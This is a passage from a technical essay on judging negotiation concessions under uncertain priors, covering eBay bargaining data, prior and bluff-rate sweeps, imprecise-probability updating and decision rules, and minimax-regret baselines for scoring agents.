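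### Evidence for the bounds

The range from 0.1 to 0.4 is assumed for the example. A real evaluation needs evidence for its bounds, and the largest source is probably eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets buyers bargain over a listed price. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) analysed over 25 million of these negotiations, from listings created in 2012 and 2013. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, answered 27% with a counteroffer and declined 40%. When the buyer made a new offer after a decline, the seller declined again 74% of the time, and when the buyer made another after a second decline, the seller declined 73% of the time.

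These are frequencies of behaviour, and turning them into a prior over types requires a model. Fitting the model from the seller example to the first two decline rates gives 27% firm sellers and a bluff rate of 0.17. But the same model predicts that sellers who have declined twice will decline a third offer 94% of the time, since few flexible sellers would be left. The actual figure is 73%, so two fixed types with a constant bluff rate describe eBay poorly. One reason may be that buyers tend to raise their offers, so the third offer a seller declines is usually better than the first. The 27% is at most a rough guide to where a prior might lie.

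The definition of insistence can greatly change the figures. Send and Serena, using the same eBay data, count a seller as insistent only if the seller makes a counteroffer equal to the previous asking price. This excludes sellers who decline an offer without naming a new price, although that also leaves the old price standing. Of the negotiations with a seller counteroffer, 1.31% had such a repetition in the first round and 5.31% had one in any round. An evaluator who took the 1.31% as the share of firm sellers would treat nearly every early concession as a capitulation.

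The eBay data support the idea of lasting types. In Send and Serena's comparison, the best predictor of whether a seller would repeat the asking price was whether that seller had done so with earlier buyers. Negotiations in which the seller repeated the price ended in a deal 9.6% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the rest. Backus and colleagues likewise found that sellers who refused at the end of a long exchange had typically moved little from their listed price.

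The prior set should depend on what the agent can observe. Sellers with fewer previous listings than the median repeated their price 1.88% of the time, compared with 0.75% for the others. Repetition was also more common for phones and gift cards than for stamps and coins. An agent that can see the seller's record and the type of product may therefore have grounds for a different or narrower range of priors than one that sees only the price.

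Data on negotiators' limits would be more useful than data on their behaviour. IACM's *Two new large datasets on real-world negotiations, freely available for research* announced data on over 250,000 wholesale used-car sales, including the seller's secret reserve price and all the offers. An evaluator could take quantiles directly from these reserve prices, but would still need to adjust them somewhat, since a seller may eventually accept less than the reserve, and dealers trading with one another may bargain differently from private sellers.

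Where no suitable data exist, the evaluator can ask experienced buyers what share of sellers are firm. *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Epsilon-Contaminated Classes (Unimodal)* argues that elicitation can realistically produce only a class of plausible priors, so it seems better to ask for the lowest and highest shares they would find credible than for a best guess. If their ranges differ, the evaluator can preserve the disagreement by taking the lowest and highest of all the answers.

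### The sweep

Sweeping the prior means calculating the verdict for every prior in the set. Economists have long done something similar with statistical models. Leamer (1983) tells a parable in which one farmer concludes that bird droppings increase crop yields and another concludes that shade does, both from the same data, which cannot separate the two hypotheses. In BITSS's *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, Leamer describes his answer to such ambiguity as sensitivity analysis, including tools that match a set of priors with the set of conclusions it produces. His extreme-bounds analysis looks at the lowest and highest estimates that the permitted assumptions can give. The finding is fragile if these have opposite signs.

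For a concession, the corresponding procedure is:

1. Fix the prior set and the bluff rate before reading the transcripts.
2. For each decision, work out what every option would pay against every type. This gives the posterior at which the best choice changes, which is 1/2 in the example.
3. Calculate how many times likelier the counterpart's behaviour so far would be from a firm type than from a flexible one. After *n* insistences, this likelihood ratio is 2ⁿ.
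4. Divide the odds at the threshold by the likelihood ratio. The result is the odds at the tipping prior.
5. Compare the tipping prior with the prior set. If the whole set lies below it, the agent should have held under every prior. If the whole set lies above it, the agent should have conceded under every prior. Otherwise the verdict depends on the prior.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other bluff rates.

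In the example, the odds at the threshold are 1, so the tipping prior is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). The table shows the better choice at each end of the range and, in brackets, the loss from making the other choice.

| Insistences | Tipping prior | Prior of 0.1 | Prior of 0.4 | Verdict over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | hold (16.0) | hold (4.0) | conceding is capitulation |
| 1 | 1/3 | hold (12.7) | concede (2.9) | depends on the prior |
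| 2 | 1/5 | hold (7.7) | concede (9.1) | depends on the prior |
| 3 | 1/9 | hold (1.2) | concede (13.7) | depends on the prior |
| 4 | 1/17 | concede (5.6) | concede (16.6) | holding is rigidity |

Under every prior in the range, a buyer who accepts 80 before the seller has insisted has capitulated, and a buyer who still holds out after four insistences is being rigid. From one to three insistences, the evaluator can't call either choice an error without narrowing the range. Even so, after three insistences, conceding loses at most 1.2, while holding could lose 13.7.

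The calculation in step 4 is a reverse-Bayes method. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who applied it to extra-sensory perception in 1950. Suppose someone tries to guess random digits from 0 to 9, and a person with the ability would always be right. Each correct guess then multiplies the odds that they have the ability by 10. After 20 correct guesses in a row, anyone whose prior odds were above 10⁻²⁰ should think the ability more likely than not, whereas after three the prior odds would have to be above 10⁻³.

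Believers and sceptics might never agree on a prior, but each can use the calculation to see what they would have to defend. Likewise, anyone who defends the buyer for accepting 80 after two insistences has to argue that at least a fifth of such sellers are firm, which is a claim about the market that evidence can support or weaken.

Held and colleagues note that some statisticians regard working backwards as a form of cheating because it lets an analyst choose whichever prior produces the desired conclusion. An evaluator could do this by adjusting the set of priors until an agent looks irrational. For instance, if the evaluator raised the lower bound of the range from 0.1 to 0.12, holding after three insistences would count as rigidity under every prior. The evaluator therefore has to fix the set before anyone reads the transcripts.

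### Sweeping the bluff rate

The tipping priors above assume that flexible sellers insist half the time. For any bluff rate *b*, the odds at the tipping prior after *n* insistences are *b*ⁿ.

| Insistences | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
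| 4 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.396 |

At a bluff rate of 0.9, the tipping prior after four insistences is 0.396, just inside the range from 0.1 to 0.4, so the verdict that holding is rigidity is no longer robust. Almost every prior in the range now favours holding. The counterpart would have to insist 21 times, instead of four, before conceding was right under every prior.

After four insistences, the buyer should concede under every prior in the range if the bluff rate is at most about 0.58, and hold under every prior if it is above about 0.90. Between those rates, the verdict depends on the prior. An evaluator who is confident about the prior but unsure how often flexible sellers bluff can therefore be just as uncertain about the verdict. The verdict against accepting at once is the only one in the table that stays the same at all four bluff rates, because the bluff rate doesn't affect the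 calculation when there have been no insistences.

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) describes the general form of this double sweep. The analyst pairs every prior in a class of priors with every likelihood in a class of likelihoods (assumptions about how probable each observation is under each hypothesis). In a negotiation, the bluff rate is part of the likelihood. Pericchi surveys only priors, but he considers imprecision about the likelihoods typically more important.

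A flexible seller's bluffs may also be correlated across rounds. Suppose that half of flexible sellers decide from the start to insist throughout and the other half give way immediately. The first insistence still doubles the odds that the seller is firm, but later ones add nothing, because every flexible seller who insisted once will continue. The tipping prior stays at 1/3 whether the seller insists four times or 40, and the verdict never becomes robust. The rate of bluffing in the first round is still 0.5, so data on first responses alone could not distinguish this case from independent bluffing.

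A constant bluff rate is also doubtful because sellers may insist for different reasons depending on the buyer's first offer. Send and Serena found that eBay sellers were most likely to repeat their asking price when that offer was either very low or close to the asking price. Insistence after an insulting offer may be weak evidence of the seller's limit, and a seller who senses an eager buyer may be holding out for the full price. An evaluator with enough data could use a different bluff rate for each situation.

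The agent has to guess the counterpart's bluff rate as well as the prior, so the evaluator has to judge the agent's reasoning over a range of bluff rates, even when the counterpart is simulated and the evaluator knows its exact rules.

### Why not average over the priors?

Averaging the priors would give a single answer. If every prior from 0.1 to 0.4 gets equal weight, the average is 0.25. After two insistences, the posterior is 0.57 and a final offer of 60 is worth 17.1, less than the 20 from accepting, so conceding was right and holding would have meant an expected loss of 2.9.

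Averaging is the correct method for some purposes. If half of the transcripts come from street markets and half from shops, and neither the buyer nor the evaluator can tell which is which, 0.25 is the right prior. Averaging also lets the evaluator give more weight to more plausible priors, and it produces a single verdict for each concession, which makes it easy to rank or train agents.

Averaging hides disagreement among the priors. For priors below 0.2, the lower third of the range, the same concession is a capitulation with a loss of up to 7.7. A range of only 0.24 to 0.26 would give the same average, posterior and verdict, even though every prior in it supports the concession. The averaged result alone therefore doesn't show whether the verdict holds across the whole range.

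Averaging also requires weights, which can be as hard to justify as a prior. With 70% of the weight on the street market and 30% on the shop, the average falls to 0.19, and the buyer should then have held. Choosing equal weights assumes that the markets are equally plausible, which is a substantive claim even though it may look neutral.

Economists had a similar debate about extreme bounds. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, objected that looking only at the extremes had led to the pessimistic conclusion that nothing is robustly related to economic growth. He examined the whole distribution of estimates and found a substantial number of variables with a strong relationship to growth. The buyer could similarly report that two thirds of the range supports the concession. This conveys more than the average does, but it still depends on how the priors are weighted.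 The share falls from two thirds to 55% if the priors are spaced evenly by log odds instead of by probability.

Another way to get a single answer is to use the prior in the set that makes the observations most probable, a method Berger and Berliner study. Applied to one negotiation, this method would be badly biased. Insistence is always more probable when more sellers are firm, so the method would select 0.4 whenever the seller had insisted throughout, and would then count the same insistence again as evidence about that seller.

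Estimating the share of firm sellers makes more sense with many transcripts from one market. If 40% of sellers insist twice, a bluff rate of 0.5 implies that 20% of sellers are firm, but a bluff rate of 0.6 implies that only 6% are. The evaluator would therefore have to estimate the bluff rate too, for example from how the share of insisting sellers changes between rounds.

### Sets that are too wide and grids that are too coarse

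Including every possible prior avoids an arbitrary choice but rarely produces a useful verdict. Pericchi observes that the set of all distributions usually allows posterior probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. In the seller example, the tipping prior gets closer to 0 with each insistence but never reaches it, so a set running from 0 to 1 gives no robust verdict however long the seller keeps insisting. Even with a range from 0.01 to 0.99, the evaluator must excuse a buyer who concedes at once, and can call holding rigid under every prior only after seven insistences.

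Wide sets of priors cause worse trouble when types vary continuously. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* shows that Bayesian conclusions can be robust over families of priors described by a few numbers, yet brittle over sets that fix only a few features of the prior. The seller population with 90% of its members at 79 is a small-scale example.

The evaluator therefore needs a set of priors wide enough to be credible but narrow enough that some conclusions hold across all of it, and no formula determines how wide that is. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* criticizes extreme-bounds analysis for this reason, arguing that its degree of arbitrariness parallels that of the selective reporting it was supposed to replace. The same criticism applies to a set of priors, though evidence for the bounds reduces the problem. Knowing the tipping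 prior at least lets people who prefer other bounds check the verdict themselves.

The opposite failure is to test too few priors. Suppose the evaluator splits the range from 0.1 to 0.4 into three equal parts and tests the midpoints, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. After three insistences, conceding is right at all three, so holding looks rigid across the whole range. But holding is correct for priors between 0.1 and the tipping prior of 0.111. At a bluff rate of 0.9, a program that starts at 0.1 and stops before reaching 0.4 leads to the reverse mistake. It tests only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and after four insistences the buyer should hold at all three, but conceding is correct for priors above 0.396.

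With two types, the evaluator can avoid the grid by calculating the tipping prior and comparing it with the two ends of the range. With more types, the set has corners instead of ends. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) shows that under epsilon-contamination, each corner puts the whole weight ε on a single type. Every other prior in the set is a mixture of these corners. The largest loss from a given choice always occurs at a corner, so a concession that loses nothing at any corner was right under every prior in the set.

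Checking only the corners of the set cannot prove that a concession is a mistake under every prior in it. The three-type version of the example shows why. Some flexible sellers would take 70 and others 60, the seller has not yet insisted, and accepting 80 is worth 20 to the buyer. If 30% of sellers are firm and 70% would take 70, a final offer of 70 is worth 21, so accepting is a mistake. It is also a mistake if 45% are firm and 55% would take 60, because a final offer of 60 is then worth 22. But in an equal mixture of these two populations, an offer of 70 is worth 18.75 and an offer of 60 is worth 11, so the buyer should accept.

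An evaluator who tested only the two original populations would accuse the buyer of capitulating under every prior, even though an ordinary mixture of the two justifies the concession. To support such an accusation, the evaluator has to search the whole set for a prior that makes conceding the best choice and find none. When the set has finitely many corners, this search is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve exactly without a grid.

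## Bounds from imprecise probability

A sweep takes the priors one at a time and compares the verdicts. Imprecise probability treats the set of priors as a single object, with rules for learning from evidence and for choosing an action. An evaluator can use these rules to decide which actions were permissible when the priors disagree, though the same action by a buyer can be permissible under some rules and not others.

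### Lower and upper probabilities

The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. In the running example, the lower probability that the seller is firm is 0.1 and the upper probability is 0.4. The lower probability that the seller is flexible is therefore 0.6, and the upper probability is 0.9.

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book helped to establish the term "imprecise probability", interpreted these numbers as betting prices. If a ticket pays 1 when the seller is firm, somebody with the range from 0.1 to 0.4 would buy it for less than 0.1, sell it for more than 0.4, and do neither at prices in between. Somebody with a single probability of 0.25 would buy it at any price below 0.25 and sell it at any price above that.

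One reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives for allowing such a gap is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An evaluator might say 0.25 after checking the records of a thousand sellers, or as a guess. Giving the range from 0.1 to 0.4 instead at least shows that the evaluator is guessing. But the width of a range doesn't reliably measure evidence either, since two trustworthy sources that contradict each other can leave a wide range however much evidence each has.

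The entry also describes the set as a committee. Each member has a complete and precise opinion, and the range gives only the lowest and highest opinions on one question. It omits how each member's opinion on that question relates to that member's opinions on other questions, which matters when new evidence arrives.

### Evidence can widen the range

The standard way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to every member. Statisticians call this the generalised Bayes rule, and economists call it full Bayesian updating. With a bluff rate of 0.5, it gives these posteriors that the seller is firm:

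| Insistences | Lower | Upper | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

After two insistences the range of probabilities is wider than it was at the start, even though the buyer has learned something about the seller. Each insistence doubles the odds under every prior, so the highest odds remain six times the lowest. A sixfold difference in odds makes a larger difference in probability near the middle of the scale than near 0 or 1, and the first two insistences move the range towards the middle.

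This widening is fairly harmless. The whole range has also moved up, it eventually narrows if the seller keeps insisting, and every posterior would have dropped to 0 if the seller had given way instead.

### Dilation

Sometimes the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be, which is called *dilation*. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe it as a uniform loss of precision.

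Suppose that the evaluator knows exactly how common firm sellers are: 30 in every 100. Half of all sellers use a pressing tone and half a calm one, but nobody knows how tone is related to type. The seller has demanded 80 and has not yet insisted. Here are three of the possible relations:

| Relation between tone and type | Firm sellers among the 50 who press | Firm sellers among the 50 who are calm |
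|---|---|---|
| All firm sellers press | 30 | 0 |
| No relation | 15 | 15 |
| All firm sellers are calm | 0 | 30 |

Before the seller speaks, the probability that the seller is firm is exactly 0.3. Once the buyer hears the seller's tone, whether pressing or calm, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 30/50, or 0.6.

The judgment of the buyer changes too. If the evaluator considers only the prices, a final offer of 60 is worth 40 × 0.7 = 28, so accepting 80 is a capitulation with a loss of 8. If the evaluator also considers the tone of the messages, the offer is worth anything from 16 to 40, and the evaluator can no longer call the acceptance a mistake.

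Language-model tests can produce this situation. Agents in TERMS-Bench aren't told which family of counterpart they face, so they have to interpret a pressing message without knowing whether it means anything.

Critics of imprecise probability consider dilation a serious flaw. The philosopher Roger White objected that evidence of unknown relevance should not change a precise probability, and that someone who can foresee holding the wider range tomorrow should hold it today. Thinking of the set of priors as a committee partly answers him. Each member has a definite view of what the seller's tone means and updates sensibly on it, but the members disagree. They disagreed before the seller spoke, but this had no effect on the probability that the seller was firm until they heard the tone.

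The tone example also shows why the evaluator shouldn't look only at the interval. Conceding to a pressing seller is right only if more than 25 of the 50 pressing sellers are firm, which leaves fewer than five firm sellers among the calm ones, while conceding to a calm seller is right only if more than 25 of the calm sellers are firm. No single prior can therefore justify accepting 80 from both kinds of seller. A buyer who does so gets 20 on average, whereas always offering 60 would bring an average of 28, however tone relates to type.

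A modest assumption may stop the dilation. If the evaluator assumes that firm sellers are at least as likely to press as flexible ones, a pressing tone gives a range from 0.3 to 0.6 and a calm tone gives one from 0 to 0.3. Accepting 80 from a calm seller is then a capitulation under every remaining prior. If no such assumption is defensible, some researchers would rather change the updating rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one motivation for studying rules that narrow the range instead.

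### Plans that the buyer abandons

Dilation can also make a cautious buyer act against its own plan. Suppose the buyer judges each option by its worst expected value over the set of priors. Before hearing the tone, the best plan is to offer 60 whatever the tone, because that has an expected value of 28 under every prior. After hearing either tone, the worst expected value of that offer is 16, so the buyer accepts 80 and gets 20.

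The buyer's preferences before hearing the evidence conflict with its preferences afterwards, even though it expected evidence of this kind. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. If the buyer foresees the problem, it should be willing to give up as much as 8 to avoid hearing the tone. Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, that free information is worth having before a final decision.

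In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff restore consistency by updating only some of the priors. Which ones they keep depends on the buyer's preferences, the evidence and the choice the buyer faces. In the tone example, it would be enough to keep only the priors under which the seller is at least as likely to be flexible as firm after either tone. The worst case for offering 60 is then at least 20 after either tone, and the buyer can carry out the plan.

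This is a reasonable way to plan, but an evaluator should be wary of using it to score. The buyer drops some interpretations of the tone because they would upset the plan, even though the evidence doesn't count against them. It seems better to keep all the priors and score the buyer's behaviour across both tones as well as in each negotiation, since the combined score detects the sure loss.

### Discarding the less likely priors

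Another response to a wide range is to use the evidence to eliminate some of the priors. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defines such a rule, which economists now call maximum-likelihood updating. It keeps only the priors that made the observed evidence most probable and applies Bayes' rule to those.

The probability that a seller insists twice is 0.325 under a prior of 0.1 and 0.55 under a prior of 0.4, the highest prior in the set. Under the rule, the buyer therefore keeps only the prior of 0.4, which gives a posterior of 0.73, and should concede.

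Maximum-likelihood updating eliminates the range, but it also rules out the street market. Berger and Berliner's method of selecting a prior has the same bias, which has a large effect on the verdicts. With no insistences, every prior in the set supports holding. After a single insistence, maximum-likelihood updating keeps only 0.4, which supports conceding. A buyer who held out would therefore look rigid, even though holding was right for every prior below 1/3.

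The contrast is sharper under complete ignorance, when the prior can be anything from 0 to 1. Full Bayesian updating then leaves the range at 0 to 1 forever, a problem known as belief inertia. Under maximum-likelihood updating, a single refusal makes the buyer certain that the seller is firm, because the prior that makes a refusal most probable is the one in which all sellers are firm.

Maximum-likelihood updating also doesn't prevent dilation in the tone example. Every prior there assigns a pressing tone a probability of one half, so the rule discards none of them, and the posterior still ranges from 0 to 0.6.

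Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, use the three prisoners puzzle to show a deeper problem with a closely related rule, Dempster's rule. One of prisoners A, B and C will be paroled, each with probability 1/3, and the other two will be executed. A asks the guard to name one of B and C who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is the one paroled, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows which he would have preferred.

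Dempster's rule assumes the preference that makes the guard's answer most probable, which is that he always names B when he has a choice. This raises A's chance of parole to 1/2. If the guard had named C, the rule would have assumed that he always names C when he has a choice, and A's chance would also have risen to 1/2. A therefore becomes more hopeful whatever the guard answers, which is unjustified because the guard can't have both preferences.

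Gong and Meng call this pattern a *sure loss*, because it can lead to a series of bets that is certain to lose. Before the guard answers, A would sell for 0.40 a ticket that pays 1 if A is paroled, since the ticket seems to be worth only 1/3. Afterwards A would buy it back for 0.45, since it now seems to be worth 1/2. A loses 0.05 whatever the guard says and whoever is paroled. A buyer who reasoned this way could become more convinced that a seller was firm whatever excuse the seller gave.

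An evaluator can compromise between keeping all the priors and keeping only the likeliest. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) shrinks the set part of the way towards the priors that fit the evidence best. If the priors range from 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.4 fits best, shrinking the range a third of the way towards 0.4 leaves 0.2 to 0.4, and conceding after two insistences is then acceptable under every remaining prior. However, the evaluator would have to justify the amount of shrinkage, which determines the verdict in this example.

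Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes a rule under which an agent responds to new evidence by keeping the conditional beliefs in which it is more confident and giving up the others. Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating are both special cases of the rule, which also avoids their problems with complete ignorance. To apply it, an evaluator would need a measure of the agent's confidence in each belief, which a negotiation transcript rarely provides.

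For scoring concessions, full Bayesian updating is the safest of these rules. The evaluator put each prior in the set because the agent's information supports it. Two refusals don't show that a prior of 0.1 was unreasonable, since about a third of sellers would refuse twice even under that prior.

### Four rules for choosing an action

An evaluator with a set of posteriors still needs a rule for which actions are permissible. Troffaes (2018) compares the main candidates in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. All of these rules first remove any option if another is at least as good against every type and better against at least one.

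| Rule | An action is permissible if |
|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | its worst expected value is at least as high as that of any other action |
| E-admissibility | it has the highest expected value under at least one posterior |
| Maximality | no other single action has a higher expected value under every posterior |
| Interval dominance | its best expected value is at least as high as every other action's worst |

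After two insistences, accepting 80 is worth 20 for certain, and the final offer of 60 is worth between 10.9 and 27.7. Maximin permits only the concession, accepting 80, because 20 exceeds 10.9. The other three rules permit both actions. Accepting is best when the posterior is above 1/2 and offering 60 is best when it is below, so both actions are E-admissible and neither is better across the whole range. The intervals also overlap, so interval dominance excludes neither action.

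In this example, maximin gives the same advice as a prior of 0.4, because that prior is always the worst for a buyer who holds out. The buyer should hold out before the first insistence and concede after it. Maximum-likelihood updating also selects 0.4, but because that prior predicts insistence best. An evaluator who used either rule would judge every buyer as if they were in the shop with printed prices.

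Another drawback of maximin is that greater doubt about the prior can lead an evaluator to fault a buyer for a choice the rule previously required. Suppose the prior set runs only from 0.1 to 0.15. After two insistences, the final offer is worth at least 23.4, so maximin requires the buyer to hold. If the evaluator becomes less certain and extends the set to 0.4, maximin requires the buyer to concede, and a buyer who holds is at fault. This can't happen under the other three rules because, as Troffaes notes, a larger set of probabilities never makes fewer actions permissible under them.

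A maximin baseline can require an action that is not optimal under any prior. Troffaes gives an example in which the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, another pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and a third option pays 2.35 either way. Maximin selects the sure 2.35. But at every probability of heads, at least one of the two bets has an expected payoff of 2.4 or more, so the sure payment is never the best choice.

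Interval dominance has the opposite weakness of permitting too many choices. If the seller example had a third option worth 2 against a firm seller and 30 against a flexible one, its expected value after two insistences would run from 9.6 to 21.4. The final offer of 60 is worth more under every posterior in the range, so choosing the third option is a mistake. Interval dominance still permits it, because the third option's highest expected value, 21.4, exceeds the certain 20 from accepting. The rule compares one option's best case with another's worst case, even though the two may come from different priors.

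Interval dominance is quick to compute, and Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter before applying a stricter rule. He also notes that it can't be combined with dynamic programming, which Zhang and colleagues use to calculate the value of each move in their negotiations.

### A hedged offer

E-admissibility and maximality give the same result when there are only two options, so the original example doesn't show how they differ. Suppose the buyer can also make a hedged offer, such as taking part of the goods at 80 and bidding less for the rest, and that this offer is worth 8 against a firm seller and 30 against a flexible one. The table shows the expected values after two insistences, at both ends of the range and at the threshold.

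| Option | Posterior 0.31 | Posterior 0.50 | Posterior 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Final offer of 60 | 27.7 | 20 | 10.9 |
| Hedged offer | 23.2 | 19 | 14.0 |
| Coin toss between accepting and offering 60 | 23.8 | 20 | 15.5 |

The hedged offer is better than accepting if the posterior is below 0.45, and better than offering 60 if it is above 0.56. Neither alternative beats it over the whole range of posteriors, so maximality permits it. E-admissibility rules it out because it is never the best of the three actions. The buyer does better by offering 60 if the posterior is below 1/2, and by accepting if it is above 1/2.

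A buyer who tosses a coin, accepting on heads and offering 60 on tails, gets 10 on average from a firm seller and 30 from a flexible one. The hedged offer gets 2 less from the firm seller and the same from the flexible one, so the coin toss is better under every posterior in the range. Troffaes makes the same argument against his sure payment of 2.35, since choosing at random between the two bets, with the right weights, guarantees an average of 2.4. If agents can randomise freely, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same actions.

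E-admissibility best suits an evaluator who wants to fault a negotiator only when sure. An action is E-admissible if it is optimal under at least one prior in the set of reasonable priors, so an action that fails the test is a mistake under all of them, as a robust verdict requires. The linear programming search for a prior that would excuse a concession tests for E-admissibility.

The evaluator can be sure that the buyer's hedged offer was a mistake, but whether the buyer should have accepted or offered 60 instead still depends on the prior. The mistake may also be small. At a posterior of 1/2, the hedged offer loses only 1. An evaluator who wants to accuse an agent only when one available action would have been better under every prior should use maximality, and accept that it will miss some certain errors.

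### Should a rational agent have a sharp prior?

So far the set has represented what the evaluator considers reasonable. Many philosophers also think that a rational agent's own belief can be a set. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that it can't, because no acceptable rule connects such a belief to action.

His argument uses two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Somebody offers the bets one after the other, and the agent knows in advance that both are coming. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both can't be sensible.

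An agent with a single probability of rain will never refuse both bets. It takes Bet A if the probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But if the agent's probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%, E-admissibility and maximality permit it to refuse Bet A and then to refuse Bet B when that is offered.

Elga considers several ways to repair this. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 45%. But if vague evidence can justify an exact betting price, there is little reason to object to an exact probability. Alternatively, a rule could require the agent to make its second choice fit its first. The agent would then have to treat Bet B differently depending on whether it had refused Bet A, even though Bet B's possible winnings and the agent's beliefs about rain are the same in both cases.

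Isaac Levi, a main defender of indeterminate probabilities, had already accepted the conclusion that Elga finds absurd. He held that a rational agent need not use the same probability distribution in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that an agent with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard rules that permit refusing both bets, without requiring it, as legitimate.

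Elga later withdrew part of the argument, conceding in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that maximin escapes it if the agent looks ahead. A maximin agent that has taken Bet A will also take Bet B, because the pair guarantees $5. If it has refused Bet A, it will refuse Bet B too and end up with nothing, so an agent that looks ahead takes Bet A. But Elga adds that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as the cautious buyer would to avoid hearing the seller's tone.

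The argument from two bets is strong against agents that treat every choice in isolation, since they can pass up guaranteed money. It is weaker as an argument that beliefs must be precise, because an agent with imprecise beliefs can avoid the loss by planning ahead. Planning has its own drawbacks, as the tone example shows, and the dispute is not settled.

An evaluator can use a set of priors without deciding whether a rational agent's probabilities can be imprecise. Elga insists only that each rational agent has some precise probability, and he allows that the same evidence may permit several. The range from 0.1 to 0.4 can therefore be read as a set of precise priors, any of which the agent could reasonably have held. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) cites an argument by Carr that precise probabilities are permissible even when the evidence is imprecise, which would also support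 this reading.

### Unknown priors and indeterminate beliefs

The dispute matters when the evaluator has more than one decision to judge. Suppose a buyer accepts 80 from one seller who has insisted once, and makes a final offer of 60 to another who has insisted three times. The two sellers come from the same market, and the buyer has the same information about both. Accepting after one insistence is right for priors of at least 1/3, while offering 60 after three is right for priors of at most 1/9. The range from 0.1 to 0.4 includes priors of both kinds, so each action is E-admissible on its own.

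Levi and Walley each distinguished a correct probability that somebody doesn't know from a belief that has no precise value. If the evaluator doesn't know which precise prior is right, the buyer has made at least one mistake, because no single prior supports both actions. But if the buyer's own belief is indeterminate, both actions would be excusable on Levi's view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Steele made the same point about Ellsberg's choice problem. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they consider red more likely. Yet they would also rather bet against red than against blue, which suggests the opposite. An indeterminate belief combined with a dislike of unknown odds can explain both choices, but a precise, unknown probability can't.

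The evaluator should therefore decide which kind of uncertainty the prior set represents before combining verdicts from several negotiations. If the question is what one precise prior could justify, the same prior must support every decision the agent made on the same information. Excusing each decision separately requires the further claim that the agent's belief is indeterminate. It might be evidence of this if the agent, when repeatedly asked how common firm sellers are, gives about the same range each time. The excuse is much weaker for an agent that always answers with a single number.

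## Minimax-regret baselines

After two insistences, E-admissibility permits the buyer either to accept 80 or to offer 60, so an evaluator who has to rank or train agents has no single choice to compare the buyer's with. Averaging the priors would produce a single baseline, but the evaluator would have to choose the weights. The minimax-regret rule selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, which requires neither weights nor a single prior. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) credits the idea to Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951, working independently.

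### Savage's rule

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) considers the difference between what a person gets from an action and what they could have got if they had known the true state of the world. Savage called this difference "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional and likely to suggest that the person eventually learns the truth. Below, *hindsight regret* means this difference, which here is the surplus a negotiator gives up compared with the best choice for the counterpart's true type. *Loss* keeps its earlier meaning, the shortfall from the best choice under a stated prior.

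In the seller example, a buyer who accepts 80 from a flexible seller gets 20 instead of 40, and a buyer who offers 60 to a firm seller gets 0 instead of 20, so either mistake costs the buyer 20.

| | Regret if the seller is firm | Regret if the seller is flexible | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Offer 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Toss a fair coin | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Tossing a coin gives the buyer an average regret of 10 whichever type the seller is, and no other choice has a smaller maximum average regret. Savage's simplest illustration, whether to take an even-money bet, has the same structure and the same answer. The guarantee applies only to the average, so a buyer who tosses the coin will still have a regret of 20 half of the time.

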